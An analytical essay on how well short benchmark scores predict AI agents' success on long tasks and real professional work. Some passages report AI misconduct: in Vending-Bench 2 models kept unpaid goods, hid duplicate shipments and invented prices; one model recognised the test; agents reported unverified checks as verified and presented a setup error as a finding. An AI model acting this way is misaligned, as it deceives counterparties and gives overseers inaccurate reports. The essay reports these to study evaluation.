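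This assumes a perfect reviewer. If she misses one bad piece in a hundred, and any miss ruins the project, the chance of success falls to 19%. If she misses one in twenty, it falls to about 1 in 3,400. Some errors will also be hard to spot when they are made. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through, and the visible symptom typically appeared two-thirds of the run later.

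The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is doubtful for agents that often fail a task on every attempt. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have fixed only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent failed because of a plan or policy that it would have followed again, so the reviewer would have to correct the plan or policy as well as reject the work.

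## Experiments that make the same task longer

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length, so a model's lower success on them could have many causes. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by lengthening a task that an agent already does well. If the agent then starts to fail, length is probably the cause, because the task still needs the same skills. This is the most direct test of whether success on short work carries over to long work.

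### Carrying out a plan

In a 2025 experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan or because they can't carry out a plan. They supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so the model didn't have to decide what to do or recall anything from training. The model received a list that paired words with numbers. In each turn it got some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

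Even small models were nearly perfect in the first turn, so they would have scored about as well as large ones on a short test. But the large models kept the total right for much longer over many turns.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, whereas the simple step formula assumes it is constant. The growing amount of text explained only part of the decline. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of wrong answers, and found that models made more new mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Most leading models now do this, so the effect may be much weaker in them.

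### Adding steps to tasks that agents can already do

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* introduced HORIZON in April 2026, a benchmark that lengthens more realistic tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. One method inserts extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. The other combines separate tasks into one, such as looking up an order and then adding a detergent to a wish list. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025 that are far weaker than the best ones now available.

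In all four domains, success held up or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Web tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, while operating system and database tasks held up for longer. The success rates for the robot, which had two arms and three coloured cubes to move, were:

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
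| Third | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

GPT-5-mini's success rate on the longest tasks is much lower than independent errors would produce. If each of these tasks were equivalent to four of the shortest ones in a row, and the model failed each part independently, it would complete about 74% of them. A task would need about 34 such parts to lower the model's success rate to 7%.

The robot test gave the agent unusually little chance to recover from mistakes, though. It had to write out the whole plan before the robot moved, so it couldn't notice that a cube had slipped and pick it up again. The parts of the task also weren't independent, since moving one cube could knock over another. And the percentages appear to come from only about nine tasks tried three times each. If so, Claude led on the shortest tasks by just one successful attempt. GPT-5-mini did better at every other length.

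The web and operating system results have a different weakness. The researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and the model would have failed a few of the same tasks if it had tried them again at their original length. Part of the first drop may therefore come from how the researchers chose the tasks.

HORIZON sorts failures into seven kinds, and one run can have several of them.

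| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent acts on the wrong page because the new one hasn't loaded |
| Instruction | Told to use a bowl of a different colour, it uses a matching one |
| False assumption | It assumes that every database table records a creation date |
| Planning | It deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Forgetting | It filters a shop for new items and later puts a renewed one in the cart |
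| Accumulated errors | It builds a series of reports on an early table that lacks a filter |
| Memory limit | It loses earlier figures because the history no longer fits in its context |

The last three occur mostly in long tasks. In the forgetting example, the instruction to buy new items is still in the text the model can see, but the model no longer acts on it. Planning mistakes and memory problems accounted for a substantial share of the failures. The shares are rough because a language model sorted the failures, and when two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

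*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* concludes that stronger base models alone probably won't solve these problems. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because it compared two models from different companies and didn't vary the strength of either. The task lengths at which these two models' success collapsed are probably out of date, so the more useful finding is that success can collapse suddenly as a task gets longer.

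A task can also become harder when only the history before it gets longer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes web agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on a short version of a task. When researchers placed the same task inside a longer history of interactions, success fell below 10%, even though the agents still had all the information they needed. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or repeated useless actions. Nearly all benchmark questions lack the kind of history that comes with a request at work.

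### Does the ranking change?

*Beyond pass@1* is the largest of these studies. It gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with 99 in each of four bands of human completion time. Each model tried every task three times with each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. Each band contains different tasks, so the experiment is less clean than HORIZON, but it is a better test of how models rank because it covers ten of them.

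With the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76% on tasks of up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 50% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on tasks of more than two hours. The table compares the shortest and longest tasks.

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 80% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 83% |
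| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 55% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 56% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 8% |

Across the ten models in *Beyond pass@1*, scores on the short and long tasks correlate at 0.91, and the two rankings correlate at 0.80. The same four models lead at both lengths, and the same two come last. These correlations are far higher than any in the research on job applicants, partly because the ten models differ so much in strength. *Beyond pass@1* nevertheless emphasises how much the ranking changes, and advises companies not to choose models by their short-task scores.

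The changes matter more to someone choosing between similar models. The top four were within two percentage points of each other on short tasks, well inside the margin of error. GLM-4.5 Air, which scored highest on those tasks, came last of the four on the longest tasks, 16 points behind MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were one point apart on short tasks and 20 points apart on long ones. A short benchmark could therefore have ruled out the weak models but not identified the best of the strong ones.

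The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between the shortest and longest task bands, partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. One reason is that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight actions, while a software task that takes a person equally long may take 15 to 25. An agent may be able to read a long document in a single step, which would take a person a long time.

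Models also differed in which kind of work they did best. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, Mistral 24B completed 70% of the software tasks and Llama 3.3 70B completed 12%. In web research, Llama led by 68% to 45%. A buyer would probably learn more from a short test of the work they need done than from a long test of some other kind of work.

### A simulated year in business

All these tasks would take people hours at most. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but a run uses more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

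In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In Claude's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, and couldn't stock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails about a critical business failure, and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it complained about unauthorised charges. Waiting a day or two would probably have fixed the original mistake. Such breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context filled up, so a full context doesn't explain them.

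The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest average on Andon Labs' leaderboard, $15,515. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, September 2026) added scores of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. That is roughly four times the best model's average.

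Staying on task no longer seems to be the main limit for the best models. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year, show no sign of getting worse, and find good prices by negotiating or switching suppliers. If so, most of the gap between $15,515 and $63,000 comes from business skill, and a short test of negotiation might predict much of the gap.

Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made about $2,000 less than Claude Opus 5, though results vary so much between runs that this could be chance. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had come twelfth. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had nearly tied with GPT-6 Astra on an independent coding index, at 67.2 to 67.0, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*.

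Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. Its rank may therefore be weak evidence of how it would run a real shop. Longer simulations give a model more chances to notice that it is in a simulation.

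The score can also reward behaviour that would ruin a real business. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices to use in negotiations. A real supplier might sue or warn other suppliers, perhaps long after the year ended.

Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, which have risen by about $822 a month, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Profits from a vending machine need not grow in proportion to the length of software tasks, but someone who forecast these profits from the time horizon would have expected much faster growth. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, adds that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed.

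### Where errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study, examined why long runs fail by tracing each of 95 failed runs back to its first mistake. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had enough information to make the right one. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a fact or a check it had never done. Agents misread or ignored what they saw in 11%, and the rest had causes such as faulty tools or garbled messages between agents.

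The agents rarely repaired these mistakes. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, and the agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of the responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the same false belief, so the problem returned in another form. In one run, an agent assigned to check the answer noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified.

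The study covers only failures, so it leaves out most cases in which agents repaired a mistake and went on to succeed. But in most of the 11 runs where human reviewers had blamed an earlier step than the study did, the agents had corrected that earlier error and failed because of a different one. Claude assigned the labels, and no person checked a sample of them, so the percentages could change.

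The first mistakes usually came early in a run, which is somewhat encouraging for short benchmarks because only a long test could detect late deterioration. A short test could present the first few decisions of a long task and have experts judge the agent's plan. This might catch many of the early mistakes, but it wouldn't show whether the agent would later notice them.

### Failures of the harness

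Some of the failures in these experiments have causes outside the model. The same study scanned 58 runs of an agent system called Magentic-One and found that 26 had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Human reviewers had blamed 21 of the 25 failures on an agent that wasn't involved in the crash.

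Long runs are especially prone to such problems. In a trial for *Beyond pass@1*, three models on free accounts used up their daily allowance after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success by up to 15%. The main study replaced those models, but its harness still stopped any run that read more than 120,000 tokens or repeated the same action three times within six steps, so a model that repeated itself but might have recovered later counted as a failure.

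A more elaborate harness can make models perform worse. The second harness in that study gave models a notepad for important facts and showed them its contents at every turn. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, it made six of the ten models worse and helped none. Writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space that the models needed for the work. This is evidence against a simple notepad, but better forms of memory might still help.

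A harness can also change the score of a very strong model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. eWeek reports that the foundation behind the test measured 62.7% with a neutral harness and got 99.9% only with OpenAI's own software. That 37-point difference is larger than the model's lead, with the neutral harness, over Claude Opus 5's previous record of 30.2%.

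According to Chen and colleagues, measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute to success on long tasks is an open problem. Researchers could estimate these contributions by running several models in each of several harnesses. If the models ranked in the same order in every harness, a short benchmark of the model alone could still rank complete systems. If the order changed, a company would have to test the exact combination of model and harness it planned to use.

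### Longer tasks and real projects

Lengthening a task is a good way to isolate the effect of length, but it leaves out much of what makes real projects hard. When researchers combine several independent tasks into one, a person could complete it with a checklist, so it resembles METR's 1,000 separate maths problems more than a three-year project. Running the vending machine also involves much the same decisions in December as in January, so an agent that can do it for a month already knows nearly everything it needs for the year. By contrast, a company in its third year usually needs knowledge that nobody there had in the first.

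The experiments can also make agents look worse than they would be at work. Most of them give the agent no colleague to ask, and HORIZON's robot couldn't look at the table halfway through the task. On a real project, a team can usually spend another week repairing a bad decision.

A more realistic experiment would start from finished projects with complete records. Agents could take over the same project with a week, a month or three months of work left, and experts could compare the results with what the original team achieved. This would vary the length while keeping the project the same, and later work would depend on earlier work as it did in the original project. The projects would have to be private or recent, so that their outcomes were not in the models' training data.

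In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think of their own business ideas and try to earn real money. Together, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700, and none was in profit. Young businesses often lose money, so this doesn't prove that they will fail. But they have to find their own customers, while the simulated vending machine has customers from the start and a formula decides how many of them buy.

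## Benchmark scores compared with professional work

In most jobs, an experienced colleague or a client decides whether work is good enough. If models that score higher on short tests also produce work that these people rate more highly, an employer can use the scores to choose a model. The evidence for this link looks strong when researchers compare models from many years, but it is much weaker for models released at about the same time, which are usually the ones an employer chooses between.

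### One index for many tests

Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means both put the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was a little higher within a field such as mathematics or coding (0.79) than between fields (0.68).

Because the benchmarks agree this much, Epoch AI summarises them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark to the known scores, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October with 169.

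When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same figure for the 80% horizon. GPT-6 Astra scores 19 points higher than GPT-5, so by this rule its horizon should be about 14 times as long. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 214 minutes, which would put Astra's at about 50 hours. METR's November estimate for the best models was about a working week. The match is only rough, because METR changed its tasks in between and the rule may not hold equally well for 50% horizons. It is still encouraging, because METR's November measurement can't have been used to calculate the October index score.

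For older models, part of the link between Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons may arise because Epoch AI includes those horizons among the benchmarks in its index. METR's tasks are also mainly software tasks that a program grades, so the link doesn't show that an expert would accept the work.

### Agreement that comes from general progress

Scores on different AI benchmarks may be correlated because newer models do better on nearly every test. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling, but shoe size wouldn't help identify the better reader of two eight-year-olds. A benchmark score may likewise be little help in predicting which of two models from the same year will do better on another test.

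As an invented example, suppose that models gain ten points a year on each of two tests. Scores of models released at the same time vary with a standard deviation of five points on each test, and a model's lead on one test is unrelated to its lead on the other. Scores on the two tests would correlate at 0.89 across models spread evenly over five years, but at only 0.08 across models from a single six-month period. Scores on one test would therefore be little help in choosing the current model that does best on the other, although someone who studied only the five-year group would think the tests were interchangeable.

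Epoch AI warns about this problem. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from a version of GPT-2 released in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Epoch AI also included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. If two benchmarks each ranked five models at random, the rankings would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

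A correlation over several years is a reason to expect that models two years from now will do better on both tests, as long as developers keep improving whatever each test requires. But it doesn't show whether a test measures the abilities that long work needs or whether its scores merely rose during the same years.

Comparing models with the same index score removes most of the effect of general progress. If the index measured everything that matters at work, these models should perform about equally well there.

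### Two models with the same score

Epoch AI's study of its own work allows this comparison, although the researchers ran it to find out whether AI could take over their jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would have. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

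The researchers graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though Astra matches Fable on the ECI, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task. In a data centre analysis, two Claude models met the lower standard that Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

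GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had equal index scores, but Astra's work fell 35 points short of the standard and Fable's fell 18 points short, so a person would have had about twice as much to correct in Astra's. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three index points ahead of Fable 5.1, but the two did equally well on Epoch AI's tasks. In both rounds, the Claude model did better at this work than its index score would lead one to expect.

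The sample is small, so luck might explain the 17-point gap between the two models. If the difference between them varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be 12, and luck would be a plausible explanation. Running each model several times on every task would help settle this. Even then, another employer might not find the same gap, because Epoch AI's standards include its own preferences, such as those about chart style.

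The models' mistakes in research are more informative than their average scores. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A short test of its ability to write the experiment's code would probably have missed these mistakes, because the code worked. On a long project, a team might have spent months following up the false finding.

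In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This bias matters a lot for plans to have AI agents divide up a long project and check the pieces themselves, because an agent that overrates its own work will tend to stop too early.

Some requirements are much easier to meet than others, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Hong and colleagues say that the models' work on every October task would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it.

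No model met the standard on any task, also partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the organization now partly automates that step in its daily work. If tasks are removed from a test once AI can do them, models will keep failing all the tasks that remain.

### A different order on other work

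OpenAI's own comparisons favour GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of Fable's cost.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that this test gives partial credit and that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model. The missing tasks are unlikely to explain Astra's lead, since Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine than its average on the other 113 to match Astra.

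| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About equal |
| Epoch AI's own work | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra ahead by 5.5 points |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal assignments) | GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate more than twice as high |

OpenAI chose which results to announce, and they predictably favour its model. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it reports that Astra is weak at software engineering. The benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law.

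Short tests may have shown signs of that weakness earlier. Epoch AI also calculates the index for single fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. The GDPx results of GPT-6 Astra's successor fit the same pattern.

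A single overall score doesn't show differences like these. A short test in the relevant field can show some of them, but it might not show which model will misinterpret the results of its own experiment.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison, because an expert can examine the same work that a program has already scored. METR found in 2025 that agents do worse under holistic scoring. In 2026, it reported that maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, would reject about half of the code changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

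Code can pass the tests and still be hard to read or modify, or duplicate code already in the program. If maintainers reject half of the changes that pass, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks produces an acceptable change on only 40%, so the benchmark would overstate its success rate by a factor of two.

The benchmark might still rank the models correctly, since the order would stay the same if maintainers rejected the same share of every model's passing changes. The order would change if some developers had put more training into passing tests than into writing maintainable code. Maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people, so a fair comparison needs their rejection rate for human changes that pass the same tests.

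The half of test-passing changes that reviewers reject matters more as a project gets longer. Suppose ten changes pass their tests, and each builds on the one before. If each has an independent 50% chance of being unacceptable and no one reviews them, the chance that all ten are acceptable is about one in a thousand, despite the perfect test score.

The price clients pay is another possible measure of professional work. Because price and AI success were uncorrelated on SWE-Lancer, a model that solved 40% of its tasks would earn roughly 40% of the money. Clients may pay more for urgent or tedious jobs as well as for hard ones. Some expensive tasks may also take people a long time mainly because they require reading a lot of unfamiliar code, which an agent can do in minutes. So an employer can't assume that cheaper tasks are safer to give to AI.

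Even very short tasks at work can depend on information that a benchmark question would include but that employees often pick up over weeks or months. Epoch AI asked in 2025 why people still wrote their own emails when language models could write them faster. To answer an email about a job, a model would need to know whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free to talk. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would need to know what the two people had said.

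### From exam questions to research

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark with two kinds of short test. One part has 100 short-answer questions in the style of international science olympiads. The other has 60 research questions written by scientists who have doctorates or are working toward them, such as how a chemical change to a large ring-shaped molecule affects its structure and reactivity. A rubric awards each research answer up to ten points for its reasoning as well as its conclusion, and seven or more counts as correct.

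In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions in FrontierScience and 25% on the research questions. On GPQA, an older set of science questions, it scored 92%, compared with 70% for experts. Both the olympiad and GPQA scores were poor predictors of its research score. The olympiad questions were a better guide to which model would do best on the research questions, since GPT-5.2 beat the other models on both.

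The difference between 77% and 25% may exaggerate the drop in ability, because a model that earned six points out of ten on every research question would score zero. Another AI model, GPT-5, graded the answers, and the question writers discarded some questions that OpenAI's models had answered correctly. The 25% score is based on 60 questions, so it has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Models have improved a lot since, so these scores are mostly useful for comparing the two kinds of question.

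The research questions in FrontierScience are self-contained, and answering one doesn't involve months of work that builds on earlier steps, so length can't explain most of the drop. A long research project would also require skills that FrontierScience doesn't test, such as thinking of a new hypothesis and dealing with real experiments.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a new technique for training AI, a task closer to a whole project. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

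That is a poor result for models that do so well on benchmarks, but the comparison is demanding because the published technique is one that worked, and researchers whose ideas failed that month probably didn't write a paper about them. A fairer test would give human researchers the same computing budget and include those who found nothing.

### Work that clients would accept

The most favourable comparison with professionals comes from OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 professional fields. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work at least as good. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 the first model to match or beat experts on well-specified tasks.

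The Remote Labor Index also compares AI with paid professionals, but uses real freelance projects, including architecture, video, audio, three-dimensional design and web applications. It has 240 projects, according to a comment on the essay by Hong and colleagues. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a paying client would accept it.

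| System | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Best agent when the benchmark came out | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in 38.8% of comparisons on GDPval but on only 1.7% of the freelance projects. People judged the work on both tests, so the difference can't come from automatic scoring. Much of it probably comes from the kind of work, since language models are better suited to spreadsheets and memos than to animations and architectural models. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failed freelance work was below professional standard, and another 35.7% was incomplete or malformed. A company that knew only GPT-5's GDPval score could have overestimated the model's success on such projects more than twentyfold.

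Progress on the freelance projects has nevertheless been fast. Claude Fable 5's success rate is more than six times that of the best agent at the benchmark's release, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable. Better harnesses contributed to the increase, so the figures don't show how much the models alone improved.

A strict pass mark can also make progress look sudden. Work that meets 90% of a client's requirements counts as a failure, and fixing the last few faults turns it into a success. A model's average quality could therefore rise steadily for years while its success rate stayed near zero and then climbed quickly. The success rate on hard projects is a poor early indicator of progress for this reason, although it is what a client cares about.

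GDPval v2, OpenAI's newer version of the benchmark, uses longer workflows from real projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2 and 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam. On Epoch AI's work, however, both models averaged 65%, GPT-6 Astra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although the two rounds may not have used exactly the same tasks.

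### Simple tests of persistence and adaptability

Most benchmarks test whether a model has the knowledge and skill to solve a problem, but not whether it has the other abilities that long work needs. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues proposed that doing long tasks independently depends on simpler capabilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. To measure these directly, they wrote programs that generate simple tests of each, and compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, the set of real software bugs.

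A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95, and three others correlated at more than 0.8. One simple test took agents only about ten steps but correlated strongly with many evaluations that took hundreds. If this held for longer work, researchers could use inexpensive tests to estimate how an agent would do on tasks that are very expensive to run.

The evidence is preliminary. The method predicted agents' SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large error bars. Stronger models tend to do better on all kinds of tests, so general progress could produce correlations of 0.8 or 0.95 even if adaptability had no special connection with fixing bugs. When researchers try several tests, the best correlation among them is probably partly due to luck. Fixing one bug also takes much less time than most professional projects.

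A better trial of the idea would use models with nearly equal ECI scores, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers could first run the simple tests of persistence and adaptability, write down which model they expect to do better, and then have experts grade both models' work without knowing which model produced it. With enough pairs of models, the researchers could see whether the tests predict anything that ECI scores don't.

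## Success rates on tasks of different lengths inside AI companies

The experts in these comparisons graded tasks chosen for a test. AI companies can also look at the real jobs their own researchers give agents. OpenAI reported on these jobs on 6 September and 18 November 2026, and its figures are probably the best public evidence of how success changes with task length in ordinary use.

Success rates on tasks of different lengths are more useful than counts of how much code agents write, which companies also publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now contribute eight times as many lines of code a day, but notes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

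### How OpenAI counts successes

In the September report, an AI agent judges whether other agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. The analysis covers only tasks whose real outcome OpenAI could find, and it excludes uncertain cases. The chart of success over time also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 people.

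Leaving out uncertain cases probably affects success rates more for long tasks. People can usually tell the same day whether a repaired program works, but it may take weeks to learn whether an experiment was worth running. If a third of long tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 35% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 23% to 57%.

The September figures also count successes that involved human help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A 40% success rate on such tasks, for example, would mean that agents completed fewer than 20% of them without help.

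OpenAI's November report gives rates for tasks that agents completed on their own. It also uses an updated method, according to Naam, so the figures from the two reports don't form a single series.

### A test of the constant hazard

In the November report, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The longer tasks take twice as long as the shorter ones. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% at three hours would become 21% at six, which is lower than the reported 35%.

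| Tasks | March | October |
|---|---:|---:|
| About 3 hours, observed | 23% | 46% |
| About 6 hours, predicted by a constant hazard | 5% | 21% |
| About 6 hours, observed | 13% | 35% |

In both months, agents did much better on the longer tasks than a constant hazard predicts. The hazard may fall during a task, but there are more mundane explanations, each of which could account for most of the gap in October.

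Each group may mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose agents have a 79% chance of completing each easy three-hour task and a 13% chance of completing each hard one. If half the tasks are easy, the average is 46%. If the risk of failure per hour is constant for each kind of task, agents would complete 62% of the easy six-hour versions and 2% of the hard ones, or 32% overall.

The estimated human times could also be wrong. If a quarter of the tasks in each group belonged in the other, a constant hazard would produce success rates of 46% and about 34%. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and may give an agent only the six-hour jobs that look suitable and do the rest themselves. We therefore can't rule out a constant hazard within each task from these records.

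### The kind of work

Success rates varied far more between kinds of work than between these two task lengths. Two of OpenAI's figures in this table come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
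| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a similar spread in success rates across broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

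A METR-style curve drawn through the two October success rates implies that a task would have to become about 40 times longer for success to fall from 79% to 25%. Monitoring jobs may be shorter than inference code jobs, which could explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to be 40 times shorter. A manager at OpenAI trying to predict whether an agent will finish a job would probably learn more from the kind of job than from how long it would take a person.

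### Better agents or different requests

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The September report shows that between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work in the table that agents do best. That growth alone could have raised the average success rate.

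It is hard to explain the whole rise this way, though. Researchers would have had to replace inference-code tasks with monitoring tasks in about 43% of all their requests to raise the average by 23 percentage points. Many technical questions also take less than two hours to answer and so wouldn't affect these figures.

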